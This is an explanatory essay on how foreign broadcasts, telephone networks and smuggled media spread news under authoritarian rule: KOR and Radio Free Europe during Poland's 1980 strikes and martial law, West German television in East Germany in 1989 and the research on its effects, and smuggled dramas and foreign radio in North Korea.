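In September 1976 dissident intellectuals founded KOR, the Workers' Defence Committee. The government had been persecuting workers in Radom and at the Ursus tractor factory in Warsaw who had gone on strike that June against price rises. KOR gave them legal and financial help and publicised their treatment. Because few workers owned typewriters, KOR preferred to use duplicators. By 1980 its paper *Robotnik* ("The Worker") had a circulation of over 20,000.

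Some underground printers pressed ink through a framed screen. The publisher Mirosław Chojecki liked to tell how one crew, short of a helper, tied the elastic from a colleague's underwear to a chandelier so the frame would spring up by itself. While Soviet typists made six copies at a time, the best printers could make 1,500 an hour, according to Chojecki's story in Wciślik (2017), *The Rubber Waistband and the Resistor*.

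Kuroń, a leading member of KOR, noticed that Polish law did not formally ban people from sending local news abroad. Semelin describes how Kuroń turned his flat into a newsroom for Western correspondents and telephoned the émigré brothers Aleksander Smolar in Paris and Eugeniusz Smolar in London, who relayed his news to the radio stations.

KOR first used this arrangement to protect its own people. Anyone the police seized in the street was supposed to shout their name and telephone number, and Kuroń usually heard about it quickly. Radio Free Europe then reported arrests and releases every hour. Kuroń wrote that the police almost always let a person go after such a report. When Kuroń was in custody, the officer guarding him told him he would probably be out soon because his wife had already told Radio Free Europe.

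### The strike news of July 1980

The government raised meat prices on 1 July 1980, and workers at Ursus stopped work the next day. In an interview for Web of Stories, Kuroń recalled that KOR urged workers to stay inside their factories and form committees.

KOR's co-founder Jan Józef Lipski described the daily routine in another interview, *KOR monitors the strikes*. Calls came in each morning, mostly to Kuroń, from people who distributed *Robotnik* or had copied his number from a KOR newspaper. KOR checked each report, because the secret police might plant a false one to discredit the group, and then gave the news to foreign correspondents. In the evening its members turned on the radio and heard about strikes that had begun that morning. Lipski said that later records showed KOR had missed at most 5% of the strikes, though it reported some a few days late.

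In *Telefon Jacka Kuronia. KSS „KOR” wobec strajków latem 1980*, the historian Andrzej Friszke traces individual reports using secret police summaries of Kuroń's tapped telephone calls. On 17 July a Reuters correspondent told Kuroń about a strike in Lublin. Kuroń confirmed it with an acquaintance there before passing it to Eugeniusz Smolar at the BBC. He also briefed five news agencies and the *Financial Times*. Strikers in Lublin distrusted strangers who asked questions but trusted women more than men, so several women from the opposition went to the factory gates to find out what was happening.

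Kuroń did not pass all the news he received to Radio Free Europe. The activist Paweł Nowacki remembered telling him that somebody in Chełm had poured paint over a monument to brotherhood with the Soviet army. Kuroń called the vandalism an anti-Soviet provocation and refused to report it to the station. This conversation does not appear in the police summaries, but Friszke thinks it fits Kuroń's fear of giving Moscow a reason to intervene.

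### Why strikers wanted to be on the air

In December 1970, striking workers on the Baltic coast left their shipyards and set fire to Communist Party buildings, and the army fired on them. Kuroń argued in *The role of Robotnik during the strikes*, recorded in 1987, that workers had once needed to march out to let others know they were on strike, but in 1980 they only had to find a telephone. Some callers complained that nobody was talking about their factory although it was on strike too.

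Suppose Anna works at a mill in Łódź and hears on the radio that Ben's factory in Lublin has stopped work and won a pay rise. The next day her colleagues are discussing it in the canteen, so she knows they have heard it too. If they also strike and somebody calls Kuroń, she can expect workers at Ben's factory and many others to hear about it soon. The Lublin strike is also better evidence than a chalked V that workers there were willing to act, because the strikers risked their jobs.

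The broadcasts therefore made it close to common knowledge that the scattered disputes formed a national strike wave. Demands spread with the news, as when workers in Świdnik, near Lublin, asked for the same family allowances as the police and, as Kuroń recalled, workers at other factories took up the idea.

But July's strikes could have spread without common knowledge. Workers striking for higher pay need to coordinate only with others in their own factory, and they can see whether their coworkers have stopped work. It may have been enough for each workforce to learn privately that managers elsewhere were giving in.

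The wiretaps confirm that the telephone network worked much as its organisers said. They are weaker evidence of its effect on strikers, because the passages about its psychological importance summarise what Kuroń himself was telling people.

### Gdańsk behind a telephone blockade

By the end of the first week of August there had been more than 150 stoppages. On 14 August the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, which had 16,000 workers, went on strike. The strikers took over the management's loudspeakers and later turned some of them towards the street so that people outside the fence could follow the debates. They also put up a large aerial to receive Radio Free Europe, which announced their strike that evening.

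On 16 August the strike leader, Lech Wałęsa, accepted a pay rise for the shipyard and declared the strike over. Workers from other firms, who had struck in support and won nothing, called this a betrayal. Wałęsa reversed his decision, and delegates from 21 workplaces formed a joint committee with 21 demands, including a free trade union. Each workforce now depended on the others to hold out, so what they knew about one another mattered much more.

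By then the authorities had broken the telephone circuit by cutting the lines between Gdańsk and the rest of Poland at midday on 15 August and arresting Kuroń and several colleagues in Warsaw on 20 August. The strike kept growing anyway, and the number of enterprises represented by the joint committee rose from 156 on 18 August to 388 on 23 August. Messengers carried leaflets and tape recordings of the negotiations to other cities, and when the police arrested some of them, volunteers took their place.

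The historian Lawrence Goodwyn, as summarised by Semelin, considers these messengers the decisive factor because they carried detailed instructions that distant sympathisers at Radio Free Europe did not have. The growth of the strike during the blockade supports this view, but foreign broadcasts may also have contributed. Western journalists in the shipyard travelled to Warsaw almost every day to telephone their reports, and people in Gdańsk were still listening to Radio Free Europe and the BBC.

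The shipyard workers in Szczecin, further along the coast, did not want to deal with Western journalists. They signed their own agreement for an independent union on 30 August, a day before the one in Gdańsk. Evidently not every shipyard strike needed foreign attention to succeed, although Szczecin benefited from the pressure that strikes elsewhere put on the government.

The new union, Solidarity, gained about 10 million members within a year. It had no daily newspaper and hardly any access to television, so its leaders still relied on Western stations to address the whole country.

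### What martial law did to the news

General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led both the party and the government, imposed martial law just after midnight on 13 December 1981. The authorities arrested more than 3,000 people that night, including most of Solidarity's leaders, and cut private telephone and telex lines. Solidarity's press agency had been sending daily telexes to Radio Free Europe in Munich. *All the Telephone and Telex Lines are Disconnected* (Pál, 2021) reports that the last telex got through at 1:45 a.m. The telex's unknown author wrote that the arrests had begun and admitted to being afraid.

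At first, international news agencies could still send reports by cable, but by the middle of the week the authorities had cut the cables too. After a week they allowed foreign correspondents one censored telex line, which could carry only news taken from the state media. "Little is known for certain" became the most common phrase in Radio Free Europe's reports.

Radio Free Europe had to rebuild its coverage from travellers' accounts and the government's own media. The travellers included passengers on a train to Vienna, a Swedish boxing team and a Dutch lorry driver. The driver reported 66 casualties at the Wujek coal mine, where special police had attacked strikers. The state media admitted seven deaths, though the police had killed nine miners. The driver's figure was far too high if he meant deaths, but close to the 64 people wounded on both sides.

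Radio Free Europe's monitors in Munich learned about unrest in Poland by listening to censored state stations meant only for Poles. In December 1970, they picked up reports of unrest on Radio Gdańsk, and Radio Free Europe broadcast the news to the whole country within 30 minutes, according to Johnson's *To Monitor and be Monitored* (2017). In December 1981, Radio Warsaw's broadcasts again helped reveal strikes and protests in major factories.

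The authorities restored telephone connections around Christmas. Over the following years, Radio Free Europe systematically collected the underground press, which Solidarity's supporters abroad helped to supply with paper and photocopiers. Its Paris office kept interviewing Polish travellers, and staff graded their reports from A to D for reliability. Officials also leaked documents. The Wilson Center's *Cold War Broadcasting* describes an investigation into how the station obtained a confidential survey of attitudes to the Catholic Church. The Interior Ministry gave up after almost two years because too many people had had access to the survey.

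### Walks and blinking windows

Radio Free Europe could tell people that others were still resisting, but its listeners were at home and could not see each other. In February 1982 the people of Świdnik began taking walks at 7:30 in the evening, when state television broadcast its main news. Some put their television sets in the window, facing the street. The walkers could see who else was refusing to watch. The authorities responded with an earlier curfew.

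Zbigniew Romaszewski, a physicist who had escaped arrest, prepared an underground station in Warsaw, Solidarity Radio, which first went on the air on 12 April 1982. The programme opened with a flute playing a resistance song from the German occupation. It had been recorded on a cassette and lasted about eight minutes. The broadcasters asked listeners to switch their lights off and on three times if reception was good, twice if it was average and once if it was poor. Two of the organisers watched windows flash across the city centre.

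The organisers wanted to measure reception, but the test also let listeners see one another's lights. A listener who flashed her lights and saw forty windows flash in the block opposite would know that many neighbours were listening, and that they knew it too. The lights were much better evidence of numbers than chalked Vs, because one person could chalk many Vs but a household could flash only its own lights. They still showed only that people were listening, whereas the walkers in Świdnik had shown their faces.

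The police could locate the transmitter's signal in two minutes, so programmes could last no more than ten. During the second broadcast, on 5 May, two helicopters hovered overhead while police sealed off several streets and searched cars, homes and passers-by. The transmitter was across the road, in a laundry room at the top of a tower block. The station had advertised its programmes with leaflets in the area where people could hear them, so the police knew where to look.

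On 8 June the police caught two operators, who agreed to testify. In July they arrested a group that included Romaszewski's wife Zofia, one of the station's first announcers. They caught Romaszewski in August. A military court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, of which he served about two, counting from his arrest.

New groups started up in Warsaw and other towns. From 1985 some of them broadcast over the sound channel of state television, which the authorities could not jam without disrupting their own programme. By 1987 Solidarity Radio was broadcasting 20 times a week in Warsaw, with a range of one to five kilometres and an estimated total audience of 100,000. The broadcasters hoped to reach people too lazy or indifferent to tune in to foreign stations, and were delighted when a popular soap opera drew viewers to the channel.

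### Officials who listened

Some of Poland's leaders followed Radio Free Europe closely. In the foreword to Semelin's book, the scholar Adam Roberts recalls that during a visit to Poland in 1971, a member of the party's Central Committee told him that all his fellow members listened to the station's news every day. During the Gdańsk strike, Central Committee members reportedly met to watch West German footage from the shipyard that Polish television was forbidden to show.

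Officials could also read transcripts of the broadcasts in restricted bulletins. Jaruzelski studied them closely, according to Johnson, and an official in his presidential office said in September 1989 that he was a faithful reader too. Censorship had left Poland's leaders short of reliable news about their own country. They could also learn from the transcripts what millions of other Poles might have heard. They remained hostile to the station, however, and in 1983 a military court sentenced the head of its Polish service, Zdzisław Najder, to death in his absence.

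Poland suspended its jamming of Radio Free Europe under Władysław Gomułka, but the jamming returned in the 1970s. One listener called it "an everyday slap in the face" because it showed that the government did not trust its people. After martial law, the jamming came from Soviet territory and Poland paid for it. The Economist's *Radio jamming eases* (1988) reported that jamming cost at least as much as broadcasting and stopped at the beginning of 1988. By then, both Poland and the Soviet Union wanted better relations with the West, and some 600 underground publications were appearing regularly in Poland anyway.

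### How much did the radio add?

Poles could also discover how many people agreed with them without the radio, by gathering in person. When Pope John Paul II, a Pole, visited in June 1979, 300,000 people attended his first mass in Warsaw and close to a million came to his farewell in Częstochowa. Radio Free Europe broadcast his speeches live through Vatican Radio, while state television tried to hide the crowds by filming him among clergy, trees and a few elderly people.

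The government also had its own reasons to compromise in 1980. It needed Western loans, its leaders were divided, and they remembered the killings of 1970. The memory of those killings may also explain why the strikers stayed in their workplaces, though Kuroń gave most of the credit to the news service he ran.

J. F. Brown, a former director of Radio Free Europe, warned his colleagues against overrating their importance. In the Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, he describes the station as secondary in the lives of people who had more urgent problems. Interviews with about 100,000 East European travellers between 1960 and 1990 measured its audience, but they could not show which strikes would have happened without the station.

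Radio Free Europe probably made the most difference in July and early August 1980, when no union connected the factories and the government was trying to keep each strike local. Without it, news would still have travelled through railway workers, KOR activists and *Robotnik*, but more slowly, giving managers more time to settle each dispute quietly.

After martial law began in December 1981, Radio Free Europe continued to tell Poles about resistance, but the last sit-in strikes in the Silesian mines ended before the new year. Millions of people still knew that others shared their grievances, but they also knew that the army had taken over strategic industries and that the police had shot miners. The government did not legalise Solidarity again until 1989, after years of economic crisis and a change of policy in Moscow under Mikhail Gorbachev.

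## West German television and the East German protests of 1989

Protests spread from Leipzig across East Germany in the autumn of 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Most East Germans could follow the crisis on West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from most of the Dresden district in the south-east and from parts of the north-east. Researchers have compared places with and without reception to study the broadcasts' effects. Young people with reception were more satisfied with communist rule than young people without reception. There is no clear sign that protest spread faster where people could watch.

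### Who could watch

By the 1980s almost every East German household owned a television, and 85% to 90% of people regularly watched the West German channels. Watching them was illegal only for soldiers and police officers. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, youth squads from the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) tore down hundreds of roof aerials that pointed west, but this was so unpopular that the party soon stopped.

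Terrain affected television reception regardless of anyone's politics, as sunspots did BBC reception in wartime Italy. People also rarely moved house for a better signal or any other reason. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) report in *Opium for the Masses* that the average East German moved to another county about once in a lifetime. They found that the Dresden district resembled seven others in its housing, jobs and health care, and that its voters had supported the SED about as much as voters elsewhere in 1946, before television arrived. Western radio carried further than television, so people around Dresden still had some foreign news.

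### More television, more satisfaction

Kern and Hainmueller used a secret survey that East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. Its 3,564 respondents, mostly teenagers and young adults, filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts.

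Viewers and non-viewers gave nearly the same answers about the government. But people who disliked the government may have made more effort to watch, which would hide any increase in support that television caused. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts instead of viewers, using a method called instrumental variables. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

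About 98% of respondents outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden, a difference of 66 percentage points. If average support were 0.14 points higher outside Dresden, the effect of watching would be 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points. The division corrects for the Dresden respondents who managed to watch anyway. The method works only if living in Dresden affected people's opinions through television alone.

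Respondents rated three statements on a four-point scale: that they believed in Marxism-Leninism, that they felt closely attached to East Germany, and that those in power acted in line with their views. After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television raised agreement by 0.19 to 0.26 points. This is equivalent to one viewer in every four or five moving up one answer, for instance from "largely agree" to "fully agree". An earlier survey, from 1984, gave similar results, including when the comparison group came from Greifswald, a north-eastern town where most people could not receive the broadcasts either.

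Kern and Hainmueller think West German television made viewers more loyal to the East German state mainly by entertaining them. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and Western films and shows offered an escape from queues and political lectures. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Another possibility is that reports of unemployment and crime put viewers off capitalism. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but that difference could be due to chance. The leisure result fits the entertainment explanation but does not show that greater satisfaction with leisure made people more loyal.

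Applications to emigrate show the same pattern, and they are harder to dismiss as politeness than answers to an official survey, because applicants could lose their jobs. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the district, counties without reception averaged 6.03 per 1,000 between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.82 in counties with at least partial reception. This comparison covers only 16 counties. Television was not the only influence, since East Berlin had the second-highest rate of the eight districts despite good reception.

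Some officials noticed the effect. When the postal authorities wanted to remove an illegal satellite dish in the town of Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials replied that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate. But East Germany's leaders received many such reports, and in August 1988 they legalised almost all private use of satellite dishes.

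### How a march can grow from week to week

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained the Leipzig protests with a model in which people learn from surprises. As *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises it, a small protest can reveal strong opposition if more people attend than expected, and the next one may be far larger. A large protest that falls slightly short of expectations can have the opposite effect.

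Anna, a hypothetical East German, expects 2,000 committed dissidents to march on Monday, but 10,000 people turn up. She concludes that ordinary people like her have joined, and she goes the following week. If she had expected 15,000, the same crowd would have suggested to her that people were losing their nerve.

This works only if Anna knows how many people came. In Leipzig she could look out of the window, but in a distant town she had to rely on the news. East German media at first ignored the protests. When people demonstrated on 7 October, the country's fortieth anniversary, the official news described "provocative mobs", according to Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025).

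Two days later at least 100,000 people marched around the centre of Leipzig, and the security forces withdrew without firing. The historian Mary Sarotte recounts in *Time* that dissidents secretly filmed the march and smuggled a videocassette to West German stations, which showed it on news programmes that East Germans could watch. This was a return broadcast, like Radio Liberty's readings from the *Chronicle*, but viewers could see the size of the crowd for themselves. They could also see that the police had let it pass, which mattered to anyone deciding whether to join the next march.

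### Did protest spread faster where people could watch?

Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, paired counties without West German television with similar counties that had it, and found that protests spread no faster and no further in the counties with reception. In a separate survey of East German college students, those exposed to West German television were no more likely to have protested. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that this is awkward for both Lohmann's theory and Timur Kuran's, which predict that news of other people's opposition will bring more people out to protest.

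Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern then repeated the test with better data, as they describe in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They calculated the signal in each county from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power. Their protest data covered 2,734 events between September 1989 and March 1990, drawn largely from police and secret police records. Newspaper counts might have missed protests in places that Western reporters could not reach. They also adjusted for more than 20 differences between counties, such as social and economic conditions.

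Again they found no effect. The result was the same when they looked only at each county's first protest, allowed the effect to change over time, or allowed protests to spread between neighbouring counties. These checks make it unlikely that home reception of West German television greatly increased protest in a county. A modest increase is harder to rule out, since only a minority of the country's 217 counties lacked reception.

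Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, reached a similar conclusion about the East German uprising of June 1953. Observers on both sides of the Cold War had credited the uprising to RIAS, an American radio station in Berlin. But the strength of its signal did not explain where the protests spread, and Crabtree and colleagues think social ties probably played a larger part.

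Comparing dates rather than places gives a different result. In *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, Grdešić (2014) compared television news content with protests over time. In the first phase of the revolution, West German coverage of protests was associated with an increase in protest. East German news also responded to West German reports, so those reports may have changed what people who could not receive Western channels saw on state television.

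Unlike a comparison of counties, a study over time can detect an effect that reached the whole country at once. But other events can more easily distort its results. Emigration, church meetings and the government's visible hesitation could all have brought out more protesters in the same weeks that West German editors gave the protests more airtime.

### When viewers could check the state's news

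In the summer and autumn of 1989, thousands of East Germans fled to the West through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and state television censored and falsified the story. Gläßel and Paula (2019) studied how viewers reacted in *Sometimes Less Is More*. They combined 17,551 approval ratings of state media from weekly East German surveys with a daily record of West German news coverage.

Gläßel and Paula compared how places with and without good reception changed over time, as the study of wartime Italy did. They found that people with access to West German reports strongly disapproved of the state's censorship.

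This does not contradict Kern and Hainmueller, whose survey ended in February 1989. In an ordinary week, a Western film might improve a Leipzig viewer's mood, but in September the same viewer could watch refugees crossing a border on one channel and hear a false account of it on another. However, the ratings measured opinions of state media, and viewers who were disgusted with the news may still not have joined the Monday protests.

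People could also tell that the state was lying without any foreign help. According to *Ausserordentlicher Parteitag SED PDS*, the published record of the ruling party's emergency congress in December 1989, the contrast between the media and people's growing daily problems had caused outrage and stimulated the popular movement. The congress blamed the fallen leader, Erich Honecker, and his media chief, Joachim Herrmann, who had met daily to discuss the party newspaper and the television news. The party's new leaders had an interest in blaming the old ones, but their account of the outrage is plausible, since a shopper in Dresden could see what her shops lacked without watching Western television.

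### News that crossed into the uncovered districts

The comparisons between counties assume that people without West German television did not learn from those who had it, but a student from Dresden could visit Leipzig, and a worker could hear about the march from a cousin.

Suppose that without West German television, 10 of every 100 counties would have had a protest in a certain week. The broadcasts raise this to 20 in the counties that can receive them. Friends and relatives then carry the news to the counties that can't, where the number rises to 19. A researcher comparing the two groups finds a difference of only one county in a hundred, although television has roughly doubled the number of counties with a protest in both.

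There is good evidence that personal contacts helped protests spread. Buggle, Deter and Lange, in *Networks of Dissent*, traced the education and careers of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors, whose churches had sheltered opposition groups, to see which towns had pastors who knew each other. They compared these ties with weekly protest records from 645 towns and cities. A tie to a place that had just had a protest raised a town's own chance of having one the following week by up to 4.9 percentage points, which was an increase of more than 60% because protests were still rare.

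Politically active pastors might have chosen to live in rebellious towns, so the economists repeated the analysis using only ties from pastors' first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They also looked at pastors who had worked or studied in the same place a few years apart, and so had probably never met, and found no comparable effect. *How Did a Group of Pastors Help Bring Down a Dictatorship?*, from the Berlin School of Economics, explains that the pastors' ties mattered most in towns far from Leipzig, where news of the protests travelled less easily. Buggle and colleagues estimate that without these ties there would have been 380 protests in the ten weeks they studied, instead of 566.

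News that a pastor passed on did not necessarily come from television, because a colleague in Leipzig could have seen the events in person. If it did, counties that received West German television should still have begun protesting slightly earlier, and Kern found no difference in speed. But Leipzig's marches took place every Monday, so news had a week to spread between them, and a lag of two or three days could easily go undetected in the data.

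The state press soon narrowed the gap too. On 17 October it printed its first sober report of a demonstration, a few lines about the tens of thousands who had marched in Leipzig the day before. Instructions from above specified the page and column. People in Dresden could now read in their own newspapers that a huge crowd had marched and that the security forces had held back.

Television may also have had two opposite effects on protest. Years of entertainment may have made people in counties with reception more content, giving them less reason to protest in 1989, while the news encouraged them to. The two effects could have roughly cancelled out, leaving protest as common as in Dresden, where people were angrier but saw less West German news. No study has separated these effects, and television may simply have made little difference. The county comparisons are fairly good evidence that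 people did not need West German television in their own homes before they would join the protests.

### Channels that carry mostly entertainment

Kern and Hainmueller measured the combined effect of all programs on the West German channels. News alone might have lowered support for the East German government while films and shows raised it by more. Their result therefore does not show that political reporting was useless, or that adding entertainment to a news station would make its listeners more loyal.

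The result also comes from a country where watching foreign television was legal and almost universal. It may not apply where viewers risk prison, as North Koreans do for watching smuggled South Korean dramas, because having to hide what they watch from the police reminds them of the government each time.

Entertainment gave West German news an audience that a purely political station would have struggled to reach. Anna might have turned on the television for a film and stayed for the news. Because nearly everybody in her town watched the same channels and talked about them fairly openly, she could assume that her colleagues had seen the Leipzig march too. Wartime BBC listeners had relied on chalk marks to learn that their neighbours were also listening.

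A government can try to keep the calming effect of foreign television without the news by supplying the entertainment itself. Kern and Hainmueller saw this in China, which in the 2000s encouraged entertainment and commerce on the internet while strictly controlling politics. East Germany's leaders could not separate entertainment from news, because both arrived on the same West German signal. The calming effect was also limited. In the 1988–89 survey, most respondents said they felt attached to East Germany, but by November 1989 crowds were marching in districts with and without West German television.

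## Smuggled media and radio in North Korea

North Koreans watch South Korean films and dramas smuggled in on USB drives and SD memory cards, and some listen to foreign radio at night. They risk years of forced labour for watching these recordings, and the state has executed people for sharing them, whereas East Germans could legally watch West German television. Escapees say that watching is common anyway, and some say that foreign media changed how they saw their country. Yet nobody outside North Korea knows of any mass protest that resulted. In 2025 the US and South Korean governments shut down most of the radio broadcasts to North Korea.

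### How a drama reaches a viewer

In 2016 the Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, began sending North Korea flash drives and memory cards containing South Korean dramas, escapees' memoirs, foreign news and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to NK Insider's *Communication Technologies for Engaging Citizens in North Korea*, brokers carry the drives in by hand, and activists drop packages in rivers or launch them from South Korea by balloon.

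The foundation's own count is more than 138,000 drives delivered over nine years (HRF, 2025), or about one for every 190 North Koreans. It cannot know how many were watched. If watching is as common as escapees say, most viewers must get their films from traders or from each other.

Many people watch on a "notel", a cheap Chinese-made portable player with USB and SD ports (The Parallax, *How USB sticks help drive freedom in North Korea*, 2018). Viewers lend, sell and copy the files, and send them between phones by Bluetooth. Copying a film takes minutes and doesn't reduce its quality, whereas a Soviet typist needed hours to make six copies of the *Chronicle*, and the bottom one was hard to read.

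Getting new material into the country has become harder. North Korea closed its border in January 2020 because of Covid-19 and has guarded it more tightly since. In 2025 South Korea banned activists from sending balloons across the border, because President Lee Jae-myung hoped to improve relations with the North.

### Counting viewers and listeners

Like Radio Liberty's researchers, those who study North Korean audiences question the people they can reach, mainly escapees, travellers abroad and a few contacts inside the country. *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information*, published by the North Korea website 38 North, cites two surveys of radio ownership. In 2010 the research organisation InterMedia surveyed 250 escapees and North Korean businesspeople in China and found that 77% had a radio that could receive foreign stations. In 2022 Unification Media Group,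 which broadcasts to the North, surveyed 100 people inside the country and found that only about one in five had one.

The two surveys covered very different people, so the lower figure in the second may not reflect a fall in ownership. Businesspeople who travel to China can buy a radio there more easily than most North Koreans can. The second survey also covered only 100 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 12% to 28%.

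People who own a suitable radio may not use it for foreign news. The US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), the Voice of America's parent agency, backed more recent surveys of escapees and travellers. The Columbia Journalism Review's *A Secret Program Allowed VOA to Broadcast Television into North Korea* (2025) reports that about 5% had listened regularly to the Voice of America and 7.5% to Radio Free Asia, an American-funded surrogate broadcaster.

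News from the radio also spread by word of mouth. In a 2022 survey by Radio Free Asia, almost half of its listeners had passed on what they heard to family, friends or neighbours.

The evidence on smuggled films is mostly testimony. Amnesty International interviewed 25 escapees in 2025, and they described widespread viewing of South Korean shows. Most had left between the ages of 15 and 25, when people are probably most interested in foreign dramas, and none had left later than June 2020. Reports of arrests suggest that viewing continues. According to Civicus Monitor, officers raided a home in Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, in the summer of 2026 and caught four unemployed young men watching South Korean and Chinese films during the day.

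Such reports usually come from anonymous sources inside the country, through outlets such as Daily NK in Seoul. Some South Korean academics and journalists told the Columbia Journalism Review that foreign media accept shocking stories about North Korea too easily, and that escapees have an incentive to exaggerate. Reporters at the American stations rejected this criticism. Accounts from different regions and years agree on the main practices, but the details of any single case may be wrong.

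### Phones that reject foreign files

North Korea's government has built censorship into devices, whereas a Soviet typewriter could be used to type anything and the KGB had to find the typist afterwards. According to NK News, InterMedia's 2017 report on these methods drew on testimony from 350 escapees and travellers and on an examination of North Korean devices and software. That examination makes the technical findings stronger evidence than testimony alone, though the software may have changed since.

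The state's phones run a modified version of Android. They open only files that carry an approved digital signature, and they delete unauthorised media. In a typical signature scheme, the censor's computer reduces a file to a short number, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. Every phone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The phone recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if the file has no signature or has changed since the censor signed it.

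If Ben sends Anna an episode of a drama by Bluetooth, her phone finds no valid signature and deletes the file. The police don't need to know that Ben sent it, and Anna can't pass it on to Clara.

The state introduced the check through a compulsory update. Nat Kretchun, an InterMedia researcher, told Mic in *Inside the dangerous operation to smuggle free information into North Korea* that none of people's files worked after they updated their phones. They had to choose between a working phone and a device for illegal media, or keep a second device hidden.

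Another program regularly saves pictures of whatever is on the phone's screen. If it took one every ten minutes, an hour-long episode would leave six pictures. The owner can view the pictures but not delete them, and an inspector can scroll through them without technical training. Seeing the pictures also constantly reminds owners that somebody may check.

Some people have found ways around the controls. In 2026 the secret police arrested seven students at Kim Chaek University of Technology, in Pyongyang, for developing a way to bypass the state's internet firewall so they could watch and distribute South Korean videos. Civicus Monitor reports that from August the authorities searched students' laptops and phones at universities nationwide and recovered records the students had deleted. The authorities also told officials to watch students who moved in groups.

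### The law of 2020 and the executions

North Korea had long punished people for foreign media when it passed the Reactionary Ideology and Culture Rejection Law in 2020. 38 North's *Why do punishments differ when North Koreans are caught with foreign content?* quotes two of the law's articles. Article 27 sets five to ten years of forced labour for watching, hearing or keeping South Korean material, and more than ten in severe cases. Article 28 allows the death penalty for distributing a large amount of material from "hostile countries", or for organising people to watch it together.

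People who watch together learn who else is willing to break the law. The German decree of 1939 also reserved the death penalty for people who spread foreign news, but the North Korean law goes further by singling out people who gather an audience.

In April 2026 the Transitional Justice Working Group, a human rights organisation in Seoul, published a study based on interviews with 880 escapees. It found that courts and officials condemned 153 people to death between January 2020 and mid-December 2024, nearly 250% more than in a period of the same length before the border closed. DW's *North Korea ramps up executions over foreign media, says NGO* (2026) reports that the number condemned for offences involving foreign culture, religion or "superstition" rose from 7 to 38.

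These 38 cases include people condemned for religious offences such as owning a Bible, so they are not a count of film viewers. The total is probably too low because few people can describe recent years at first hand. Only 224 North Koreans reached South Korea in 2025, compared with 1,047 in 2019.

In late May 2026 the authorities publicly executed two university students in the southern city of Haeju. The students had run a secret club that watched South Korean videos and shared them with classmates, and they had written notes criticising government policy. According to Daily NK, as cited by Civicus Monitor, the secret police first noticed them because of the notes. The authorities made student representatives attend the execution.

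Sharing South Korean programmes could also endanger the people who borrowed them. Daily NK reported that in January 2022 the authorities shot a woman in her twenties and her boyfriend for watching and sharing such programmes. According to the report, they ordered about 300 residents to attend the execution, put some 20 people accused of borrowing or sharing her files in the front row, and then arrested those 20.

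### Bribes and police who watch

Punishment often depends on money. Escapees told Amnesty International of bribes between $5,000 and $10,000, several years' income for most families. One man said the police had caught him three times watching South Korean dramas, but his family's connections protected him. When the police arrested his sister, the family paid $9,000 for her release. Three of her school friends, whose families could not pay, spent years in labour camps.

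Fifteen of the 25 interviewees mentioned the "109 Group", a unit that searches homes, bags and phones for foreign media without a warrant. Its members asked for bribes, and one escapee recalled them explaining they had to bribe their own superiors. The law therefore gives officers a reason to find viewers and release those who can pay.

Bribes do not always work. In the late 2010s, Kim Jong Un ordered crackdowns that required officers to show results, and even well-connected families could not count on help. The woman shot in 2022 was the daughter of a senior security official. Hyunseung Lee, who defected in 2014, told a panel that the outcome depended on whether a case reached the central party, because only Kim's office could approve an execution.

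Many of the people who enforce the ban also watch the dramas. Kim Gayoung, a pseudonym for a woman who left North Korea in June 2020, told Amnesty International that "everyone knows everyone watches." She said party officials watched proudly, security agents secretly and police safely.

North Koreans' viewing of smuggled media may be close to common knowledge among them. But police officers and party officials watch too, so viewing reveals little about a person's politics. Someone may know that a neighbor loves South Korean dramas without knowing whether he hates the government, let alone whether he would join a protest.

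### How foreign radio collapsed in 2025

At the start of 2025, 11 foreign stations were broadcasting to North Korea on 25 frequencies at 11 p.m. By the summer, there were five stations on six frequencies. Daily broadcasting, counting each frequency separately, fell 79%, from 415 hours to 89, according to 38 North.

The Voice of America and Radio Free Asia stopped their Korean radio broadcasts after President Trump signed an order in March 2025 to dismantle the U.S. Agency for Global Media. Trump said the networks were wasteful or had a liberal bias. In early July, four stations believed to belong to South Korea's National Intelligence Service also stopped broadcasting. One of them, Echo of Hope, had been on the air without a break since 1973.

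In August the South Korean military closed its own station, Voice of Freedom, according to The World's *In South Korea, it's getting harder to push for human rights* (2025). The station had supplied 24 of the remaining 89 hours, so its closure left about 65, 84% below the original level. This is close to the 85% fall that 38 North estimated later in the year, as reported in The Independent's *Teams sending uncensored news into North Korea now face major crisis*.

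South Korea's government hoped that stopping its broadcasts would ease tensions. Its unification minister called radio and loudspeaker broadcasts "a relic of the Cold War". It also switched off its loudspeakers at the border, and South Korean officials said the North had done the same. In November 2026, the North's loudspeakers were visible again at two places on the border but silent (Betts and O'Carroll, 2026, *North Korean loudspeakers visible at border, but no broadcasts heard*).

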